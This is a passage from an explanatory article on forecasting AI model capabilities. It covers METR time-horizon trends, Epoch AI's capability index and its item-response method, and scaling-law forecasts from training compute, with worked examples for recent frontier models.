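On the revised tasks, GPT-5 is well over his line of 165 minutes. But o3 also did better, and the ratio between them is still just below the one he forecast. The ratio is the fairer test, since he was forecasting improvement over o3 and could not have known how METR would change its tasks. Even so, the revision raised the ratio considerably, from 1.49 to 1.77. Over the 113 days between the two releases, the original ratio implies a doubling time of 197 days, which supports the slow trend, and the revised ratio implies 137 days, which is close to the fast trend.

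In his post after the release, Greenblatt had drawn his conclusions from the first estimates. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He thought the faster pace in 2025 might come from a single jump at o3, followed by progress at nearly the old rate, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

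A commenter asked whether this was too large a change after one release, since OpenAI might have cared more about making the model cheap to run than about setting records. That objection looks stronger in hindsight. Starting from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes, a 170-day doubling time gives about 7.5 hours for early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Even METR's corrected estimate for that model was 12 hours.

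### Which trend to extend

A week before Opus 4.6 came out, METR published doubling times for three periods and a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the doubling rule gives three forecasts, one for each doubling time. These forecasts were calculated after the release, but all the inputs were public before it.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
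|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.9 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours |

METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, far above all three. Going from 320 minutes to 14.5 hours in 73 days would require the horizon to double every 51 days. The later correction to 12 hours narrows the gap, but it also affected other recent models, so comparing 12 hours with the uncorrected 320 minutes slightly understates the jump.

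Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% around October 2024, and growth in the ECI by 90% around April 2024. A trend fitted to data since 2019 mixes the slower and faster rates, which is a reason to use a shorter period. But a short period contains few models, so one unusual result can change the slope a lot. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere between 7.3 and 8.6 hours.

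For a model due in two or three months, uncertainty about the baseline matters more than the choice of trend. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Extending both ends with the 89-day doubling time gives 5.0 to 21.5 hours, a far wider range than the three trends produce. The range would have been wider still on the older tasks, where METR's interval for the same model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

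Over longer periods, the choice of trend matters most. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times give forecasts of 122, 45 and 22 hours for the end of 2026. Cotra's January median of 24 hours is close to the forecast from the slowest trend, and her March guess of more than 100 hours is close to the forecast from the fastest, so one new model had in effect moved her from one end of the range to the other.

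A model can also be above trend on one measure and below it on another. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI when Epoch AI's fitted line was at 157.1, yet it made a record jump in time horizon. A forecaster who saw only the ECI score would have had no reason to expect that jump.

METR relies on the trend in its own safety assessments. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, extended the trend forward, and compared the predicted capabilities with the dangers it was concerned about. METR described the model's result, 2 hours 42 minutes, as on trend. Growth since GPT-5 looks slow, however, because the result was only 18% longer than GPT-5's after 104 days, when a 196-day doubling time would have added 44%. Both readings fit easily within METR's interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

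### GPT-6 Astra on the ECI

The linear rule seems to do much better for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has an ECI of about 162, and Astra came out 133 days later. At 14 points a year, the expected gain is 5.1 points, which gives a forecast of about 167. Epoch AI scored Astra at 167. This calculation, too, was made after the fact, and the forecast looks less accurate with other baselines.

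| Baseline | ECI | Forecast for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | 166.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, the frontier score, June | 162.5 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, July | 161.1 | 163.2 |
| Epoch AI's fitted line | none | 165.3 |

The fairest test is Epoch AI's line, because Epoch AI published it before Astra came out. Its forecast was good but 1.7 points too low, or about six weeks of progress, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. The calculation from GPT-5.5 Pro came closer only because that model was 1.6 points above the line in April and Astra was above it by a similar amount.

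GPT-5.5 Pro's score has also changed. Its first score on the index was 159, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. Someone using that figure in April would have forecast about 164 for Astra.

### A record may be partly luck

A model's benchmark score depends on its ability and on luck, such as whether the tasks happen to suit it. The model with the highest score was probably luckier than most. A forecaster who uses that score as her baseline and adds a full period of progress assumes that the next model will be equally lucky.

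Forecasts based on GPT-5.5 Pro illustrate the risk. Adding 14 points a year to its score gives 164.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 165.2 for Claude Opus 5, both released in July. They actually scored 161.1 and 161.6, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro itself. The gap was not all luck, because OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power per answer than its standard ones. Starting instead from the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, the same rule gives 161.6 for Sol, about half a point above its actual score. A baseline should therefore come from the same product tier where possible.

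One remedy is to move an unusual baseline part of the way back towards the trend:

adjusted baseline = trend value + w × (measured score − trend value)

The weight w is the share of the usual scatter around the trend that comes from real differences between models. It is close to 1 when measurements are precise and close to 0 when they are very noisy. For time horizons, the calculation should use logarithms. For Opus 4.6, the 131-day trend gave 7.9 hours and METR's first reading was 14.5 hours, so a weight of one half gives an adjusted baseline of 10.7 hours. The first reading was later corrected to 12 hours, so the record was partly an error, although Claude Mythos Preview's later result suggests that much of the jump was real.

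### A named model need not set a record

Epoch AI fitted its line only to the 13 reasoning models that each had the highest ECI at release, and its interval is for the next model to set a record. Using that line for a named model assumes the model will set a record, and many flagships don't. From Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic released seven Opus models, and none set an ECI record. On average they were 3.7 points below the line at release, or about three months behind. Someone forecasting the next Opus model should subtract a similar amount from the line, or extend the Opus series by itself.

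A new model can even score below the one it replaces. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.1 has an ECI of 149.6 and GPT-5 has 150.0. An earlier edition had GPT-5.1 slightly ahead, at 150.3, so the difference is too small to say which is better. Still, a new version could realistically bring no improvement.

A forecaster who expected GPT-6 Astra to clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's combined index would have been wrong on the first version of the index but right on the revised one. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported the firm's initial finding that Astra performed about as well as Sol. On the revised version, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1.

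Manifold's *Will any frontier model score LOWER than its predecessor* let people bet on such reversals. The market would resolve Yes if, during 2026, one of the ten best-funded AI companies published a major benchmark score for a successor model that was at least 2 percentage points below its predecessor's. Results from outside testers didn't count. On 9 May 2026, the market probability was 43%, though only a handful of people had traded.

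The market's creator had started at 15%, because companies choose which results to publish and have little reason to advertise a decline. The creator also thought that safety training might reduce some capability, and that random variation might produce a 2-point drop near the top of a scale. Another trader answered that ten companies, many releases and many benchmarks gave a lot of chances for a single reversal. One trader betting on No was persuaded by that argument and raised the estimate from 15% to 40%.

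The price is weak evidence about any one model. If the companies released 30 successors in the year and each had an independent 2% chance of a published decline, the chance of at least one would be about 45%. Declines should be more common on independent tests than in the companies' own results, since outside testers have no reason to hide them. A forecast for a named model should therefore put some probability below its predecessor's score, even when the trend is clearly upward.

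## Estimating one benchmark from a model's other scores

The trend forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra used only older models and elapsed time. Once a developer has published some of a new model's scores, a forecaster can use them to estimate its result on a benchmark nobody has run it on yet. She first has to make the scores comparable, because 40% on a hard test may require a better model than 90% on an easy one.

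### One scale for many benchmarks

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. They assumed that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, but levels off near 0% on a test that is far too hard and near 100% on one that is far too easy. An S-shaped curve has both properties. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this one:

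performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

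For calculations by hand, the formula is easier the other way round:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

For a model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI, the left side is 0.94. Dividing by 0.21 puts the model 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at an ECI of about 150. The first formula then predicts 59% on WeirdML.

### How overlapping results fix the numbers

The slopes and difficulties in that calculation also have to be estimated from test results. The example below uses invented scores and fixes the capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 130 and 150, as the real index does.

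| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | not run | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 25% | 150 |
| Model X | 90% | 45% | 155.8 |
| Model Y | 95% | not run | 161.2 |

On benchmark A, the log ratio rises from −1.39 for Sonnet to +1.39 for GPT-5. That is a rise of 2.77 over 20 points of capability, so A has a slope of 0.139 and a difficulty of 140, halfway between the two models. Model X scored 90% on A, which puts its capability 15.8 points above that difficulty, at 155.8. GPT-5 and Model X also have scores on benchmark B, which give B a slope of 0.154 and a difficulty of 157.2. Model Y scored 95% on A, so its estimated capability is 161.2 and its predicted score on B is 65%.

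Without the two fixed models, the example would have no unique answer. The predicted scores stay the same if we add ten points to every capability and difficulty, or if we double all the distances between them and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues made the answer unique by fixing the slope and difficulty of one easy benchmark instead of fixing two models.

The example has as many scores as unknowns. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about five scores per unknown, so no set of values fits every score and the software searches for the values with the smallest total error. Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The reason for this rule is that a small change in a score near 0% or 100% can change a prediction a lot. In the example,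 if Model Y had scored 93% on A instead of 95%, its predicted score on B would have been 56% instead of 65%.

### From capability to a time horizon

A time horizon is not a percentage, so it needs another step. The usual method is to take the models that have both an ECI and a horizon from METR and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

ln(time horizon) = a + b × capability

Each extra point of capability then multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Ho and colleagues fitted the line to a random 60% of the models and tested it on the other 40%. On their original scale, the fitted horizon in minutes was exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58). GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on that scale, which gives it a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's first estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. On the ECI scale, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb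 of 5.

The line had an R² of 0.85 on the models held back for testing, so it accounted for 85% of the variation in their log horizons. Single benchmarks usually predicted less well, with a median R² of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means that guessing the average horizon would have worked better, even though METR's tasks are also mostly about software. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, and Ho and colleagues caution that a high R² is much easier to get with so few.

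### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Opus and OpenAI released Codex on 5 February 2026. One forecaster asked Twitter followers to guess the time horizons METR would measure, and the answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex. The forecaster then added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data and refitted the capability scores on ten benchmarks. Next, the forecaster regressed log horizon on capability for eight models that METR had measured, giving the most capable model twice the weight of the least capable.

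Codex had published scores on only three of the ten benchmarks and Opus on four. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The fit matched the followers' estimate for Codex but gave a far higher one for Opus, mainly because of Opus's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The forecaster distrusted that estimate and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

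Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and a refit that included them put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, though nobody had retested either model. The order changed because Gemini's scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. SWE-Bench Pro is a programming test on which Codex had a score and Opus did not. METR published its results for both models on 20 February, the day the forecaster added the refit. Aigazine reported the first figure for Codex, and *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists the values after METR's correction in March.

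| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average of followers' guesses | 7.9 h | 8.7 h |
| Forecaster's adjusted guess | 8.7 h | 8.25 h |
| METR's first estimate | about 14.5 h | about 6.5 h |
| METR's corrected estimate | 12.0 h | 5.8 h |
| METR's interval | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.2 to 14.3 h |

The adjusted guess was 27% too low for Opus and 42% too high for Codex. These errors almost cancel, with a geometric mean of 8.5 hours for the guesses and 8.4 for the results. The forecaster got the general level of the new models right but expected them to be nearly equal, whereas METR's estimate for Opus was twice its estimate for Codex. For Opus, the guess was only a little better than the 7.9 hours from the 131-day trend.

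Both guesses lie inside METR's intervals, and part of the gap between the models may be luck. METR found that Opus 4.6's high result depended heavily on a few public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the result mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The guess for Opus 4.6 would have been too high compared with the horizon from METR's private tasks alone.

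### Three forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it published its own version of the ECI, which included its internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI used this index to forecast the time horizons of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The post appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and before METR published its result for Mythos on 8 May, so it was a genuine forecast. The consultant read the capability scores off Anthropic's chart, fitted the usual line, and reported an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon.

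The forecast time horizon for Opus 4.7 was 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80%. METR lists the model among the recent ones without a time horizon. For Mythos Preview, other forecasters got very different numbers.

| Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight-line fits | about 16 h | 2.7 to 2.8 h |
| Anthropic's internal ECI | 40.3 h | 5.5 h |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 h | no forecast |
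| METR, early version of the model | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

Donahue used scores that developers had published for models from several companies. His line put Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours, well below its measured 12 hours, and he used the same line to forecast Mythos's horizon. If he had assumed that Mythos would exceed the line by as much as Opus 4.6 had, he would have forecast about 21 hours.

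*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, a gain that used to take roughly six months. With a doubling every three months, six months of progress would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 48. The post gets its 87-hour figure instead from Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up, 4.28 times, which turns the two months between the models into 8.6 months of normal progress. It warns against putting much confidence in such numbers.

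METR's result doesn't show which 50% forecast was best, since all three are compatible with "at least 16 hours". At 80%, the forecast from Anthropic's index was 77% too high and Donahue's was about 10% too low. However, METR tested a version of Mythos from February or March, while both forecasts used scores for the version Anthropic announced in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant's follow-up, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. If the April version was also better at software, the error in the index forecast was smaller than it looks and Donahue's was larger.

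### Why a near-perfect fit can still miss

R² measures how closely a line fits the points used to draw it. Time horizons for Claude models range from about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 180. A range this wide makes errors look small. If the models were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.99 would still allow a typical error of about 16%, even for a model in the middle.

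Mythos was beyond the end of the range, where the shape of the curve matters too. Donahue fitted several curves to the same 19 models:

| Curve | R² | Forecast for Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 h |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 h |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 h |

The cubic fits best but gives the least believable forecast, a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6's for a more capable model. It is flexible enough to follow the existing points closely, but there are no data to constrain it beyond them. When Donahue used only the 14 models released since OpenAI's o1, the line and the quadratic agreed on about 16 hours at 50%, but at 80% the line still gave 2.7 hours and the quadratic 1.4.

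The capability score is also an estimate. Anthropic said that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos's score precisely, and because the forecast doubles every 5 points, an error of 5 points doubles or halves it. For its Opus 4.8 launch, Anthropic recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25. In the consultant's follow-up, the forecast for Mythos fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8 at 50%, and from 5.5 to 4.6 at 80%.

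A better test than R² is to leave out a model, refit the line and predict the missing result. Donahue did this for each of the 14 recent models and found a median error of 9%. The error for a new flagship would probably be larger, because most of the omitted models had neighbours on both sides. His line was about 25% too low for Opus 4.6 even though the fit included that model. Leaving out the newest models and measuring the forecast errors is a more useful test of a method for forecasting the next one.

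### Correcting for unpublished scores

Item response theory accounts for the difficulty of the tests a model took, but it treats missing scores as missing by chance, even though a developer can choose which scores to publish. In February, the forecaster noticed that Anthropic had published a strong ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.6 but no SWE-Bench Pro score, and suspected that both companies had picked favourable tests.

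Selective reporting can have a large effect even when every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, and the capability implied by each has a random error of typically 5 ECI points. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 4.5 points too high, which makes the forecast horizon 86% too long. Inflation in the individual scores matters less. Donahue compared 180 pairs of results and found that developers' own figures were on average 1.13 percentage points higher than outsiders'. For a score near 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.14, that adds about 0.3 ECI points and lengthens the horizon by less than 5%.

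One correction uses the method's error on the same developer's earlier model. Gemini 3 Pro's actual horizon was 18.5% below the February method's estimate. The refit put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 11 hours, and the same discount lowers that to 9. The forecaster expected a smaller shortfall this time, partly because a single large miss is usually partly bad luck. The forecaster also trusted Google's list of scores more because it was long and included a fairly weak score on a test of office work. Halving the discount gives 10 hours.

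Another correction is to use the benchmarks that the developer published for its previous model. If one is missing for the new model, the forecaster can assume no improvement on it and see how much her estimate falls. That assumption is often too harsh, since companies also drop tests that have become too easy, but it gives a useful lower figure. Whichever correction she uses, she should use developer-reported scores for the older models in the regression too. Otherwise the new model gets credit for flattering scores that its predecessors didn't have.

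A single unusual score can dominate a short list. If three benchmarks put a model at 155 and a fourth at 167, the average is 158, and the extra 3 points lengthen the forecast horizon by about half. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause this. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new tests because few models have done well on them yet, so the first model with a high score is rated too highly. That fits what happened with ARC-AGI-2 before Gemini 3.1 Pro's results came in. Refitting without each benchmark in turn shows how much the forecast depends on any one of them. The median of the separate estimates is also safer than the average, and in this example it is 155.

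### Models with different strengths

Even with every score published, one capability number can't describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These differences between actual and predicted scores (residuals) suggest that the companies were optimising for different things.

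In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculates separate versions of the ECI for different subjects. Astra scores 166 overall, slightly less than in Epoch AI's earlier data, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. At 5 points per doubling of time horizon, the overall index implies that Astra's time horizon is about 30% longer than Fable's. If the software index converts at the same rate, it implies that Astra's time horizon is about a third shorter. METR's older tasks are mostly about software, so the software index is probably the better guide to them.

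A forecaster can also add a correction for each developer, based on how its earlier models compared with the regression line. This correction can mislead, as it did in the February forecast. Anthropic's earlier models had scored slightly lower in METR's tests than the method predicted, and several of OpenAI's had scored higher. The forecaster lowered the estimate for Opus partly for this reason, but METR's next results reversed the pattern for both companies. The regression included only eight models, so each developer's correction was based on a handful of results, and the forecaster should probably have ignored most of it.

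### Combining the estimate with the trend

The estimate from other scores is informative but noisy, so averaging it with the trend gives a better forecast. The formula for moving an unusual baseline towards the trend works here too, again in logarithms, with this estimate in place of the measured score. The estimate's weight, w, now depends on the past errors of both methods. If those errors are unrelated, w is 0.5 when the methods have been equally accurate, and 0.8 when the typical error from other scores has been half as large as the trend's.

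For Mythos Preview, the 131-day trend from Opus 4.6 gives 16.6 hours at 50% success and 1.6 hours at 80%. Averaging these equally with the forecasts from Anthropic's index gives about 26 hours and 3 hours. The 80% figure is close to METR's 3 hours 6 minutes, but the average was calculated in hindsight with an arbitrary weight, and METR tested the earlier version of the model. A better reason to average is that the forecasts from Anthropic's index implied a very large jump and were based on a capability score with wide error bars.

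### When the benchmark runs out of hard tasks

METR also could not have confirmed the 40.3-hour forecast, as the consultant pointed out in advance, because the longest task in its set at the time took people 30 hours and very few took more than 16. Even if Mythos's true horizon was above 40 hours, a bettor could have lost a bet on "over 40 hours" or had it cancelled.

METR could still measure the 80% horizon, which gives a rough check on the 50% horizon. For the models since GPT-5 in Donahue's table, the 50% horizon is about 4 to 10 times the 80% horizon. Multiplying METR's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes by those ratios gives 13 to 32 hours, and the lower limit of 16 hours narrows that to 16 to 32. So a 50% horizon of 40 hours for the early version looks unlikely, and 87 hours very unlikely, unless its success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer.

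But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to how METR fits its curve. Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours, so a few careless failures on easy tasks can change it a lot. A similar increase would take Mythos from 3 hours 6 minutes to above the forecast of 5.5 hours, but a bet on METR's published figure depends on the curve METR actually uses.

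These conversions apply only to tasks like those used to derive them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons estimated from the ECI with the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and tasks of 9 minutes at Google. The ECI-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that they may be right for the benchmark itself, and a bet on METR's number depends only on the benchmark.

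METR's tasks have since become less like its old software tasks. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. A line fitted to the old tasks gives little guidance about such work, so a forecaster needs several models' results on the new tasks before using the method again.

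## Forecasting from training compute and smaller models

Estimating one benchmark from others works only once a model has some scores. The company building the model can forecast before the main training run has finished. It trains much smaller models with the same recipe, plots their results against the computing power (compute) used to train each one, and extends the curve to the full-sized model. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model because they know neither the recipe nor the compute.

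### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. The first was for the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a curve to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

loss = a × C^b + c

C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

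The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rates:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, so their pass rates on those problems are difficult to measure. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one it charted, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

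An example with invented numbers shows why low pass rates are a problem. Suppose a model with a ten-thousandth of the full-sized model's compute has a typical pass rate of 0.7%, and one with a thousandth has 5%. The formula gives 52% for the full-sized model. If the second model had a rate of 4%, the forecast would be 42%. Using more small models makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them.

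OpenAI's result was impressive, but it was not a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%. It left out some problems, and it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rates, which doesn't determine the average pass rate. For example, pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average as two pass rates of 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a percentage gives 30% for the first pair and 50% for the second. To set a line on the overall score, a forecaster would also need to know how pass rates vary across problems.

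### Why a predictable loss does not guarantee a predictable score

Loss averages over a huge number of words, so it tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, but most benchmarks only count answers as right or wrong. If a problem takes ten independent steps and the model must get all of them right, improving its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its score from about 35% to 60%.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because the scoring method weakens the link between compute and performance. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this effect in five families of models and twelve benchmarks. One benchmark was the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. For about 90% of its questions, the log-probability that models gave the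 right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when the researchers compared the right answer only with the other listed options, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the link further.

The link weakens because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong one 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it gets the question wrong while the small model gets it right.

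*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. The experimental setup mattered too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but not in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the problem to averaging, which hides how well a model predicts particular words. A neural network given the individual word probabilities predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than logistic curves did.

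Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) got better results by fitting accuracy directly to compute, without using loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they used a formula much like OpenAI's to forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. Their errors averaged 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics.

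This is consistent with the 39% figure because Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed, and excluded scores close to random guessing from the fit. A developer can control most of these conditions, so the 2-point error is probably a better guide to the accuracy it can achieve when extrapolating a short distance.

Longer extrapolations are harder. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, forecast the mathematics results of the largest model in the open Pythia family from smaller and less-trained versions. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI had extrapolated ten times further when forecasting HumanEval results, though its selection of problems probably helped.

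A forecast can also use the first part of the main run. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast from 25 August 2026 for the largest training run of Marin, whose results are public. The forecast used 77 measurements of loss from four smaller runs and five from the first 4% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official curve, which was based only on the smaller runs. Without the five early measurements, the same method had an error of 0.079, so including them mattered more than the choice of method. The run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecast for the finished model was not tested.

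### Training after the base model

These curves describe a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Before release, companies train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied about 7,000 models, most with this further training. For each level of base-model compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period's models still fit the next period's. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute.

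Base models already scored close to the top 2% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Compute is therefore a better guide to the score a company could achieve than to the score a particular model will get. Even for the top 2%, knowing the compute reduced the forecasting error on later models by only about a fifth, compared with using one constant score per benchmark.

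Reinforcement learning has its own curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the pass rate as

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. But that is only one doubling, and they measured the pass rate on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Changing the numerical precision of one calculation raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, so an outsider who knew the exact compute could still miss by a lot.

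*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts extrapolating to as much as twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a base model's loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning better than scores after fine-tuning on examples alone. A developer with a consistent training recipe may therefore be able to forecast the finished model's score quite well from the base model.

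The compute a model uses when answering matters as well, as the spread of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores across effort settings shows.

### Six ways to forecast without the recipe

Early work on public models gave outsiders some reason to think they could forecast scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report that Owen's 2024 study found compute could predict the combined score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not scores on individual tasks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) explained that mixing companies' models is difficult because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. But they also found that one general factor accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores.

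Ruan and colleagues used that factor and two smaller ones to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on tasks with several steps, based on the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. The prediction also needed GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, so the approach, like the item response method behind the ECI, can't produce a line for a model that has no scores.

Pimpale and colleagues looked for a method that could. They started from either a model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for models trained on more text than is efficient for their size. From each starting point they tried three routes to a benchmark score:

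- an S-shaped curve straight to the score;
- a straight line to the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and then an S-shaped curve to the score;
- the same two steps with a general capability score, calculated from other benchmarks, in place of the rating.

They tested the six combinations on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each combination to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for frontier models only.

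| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |
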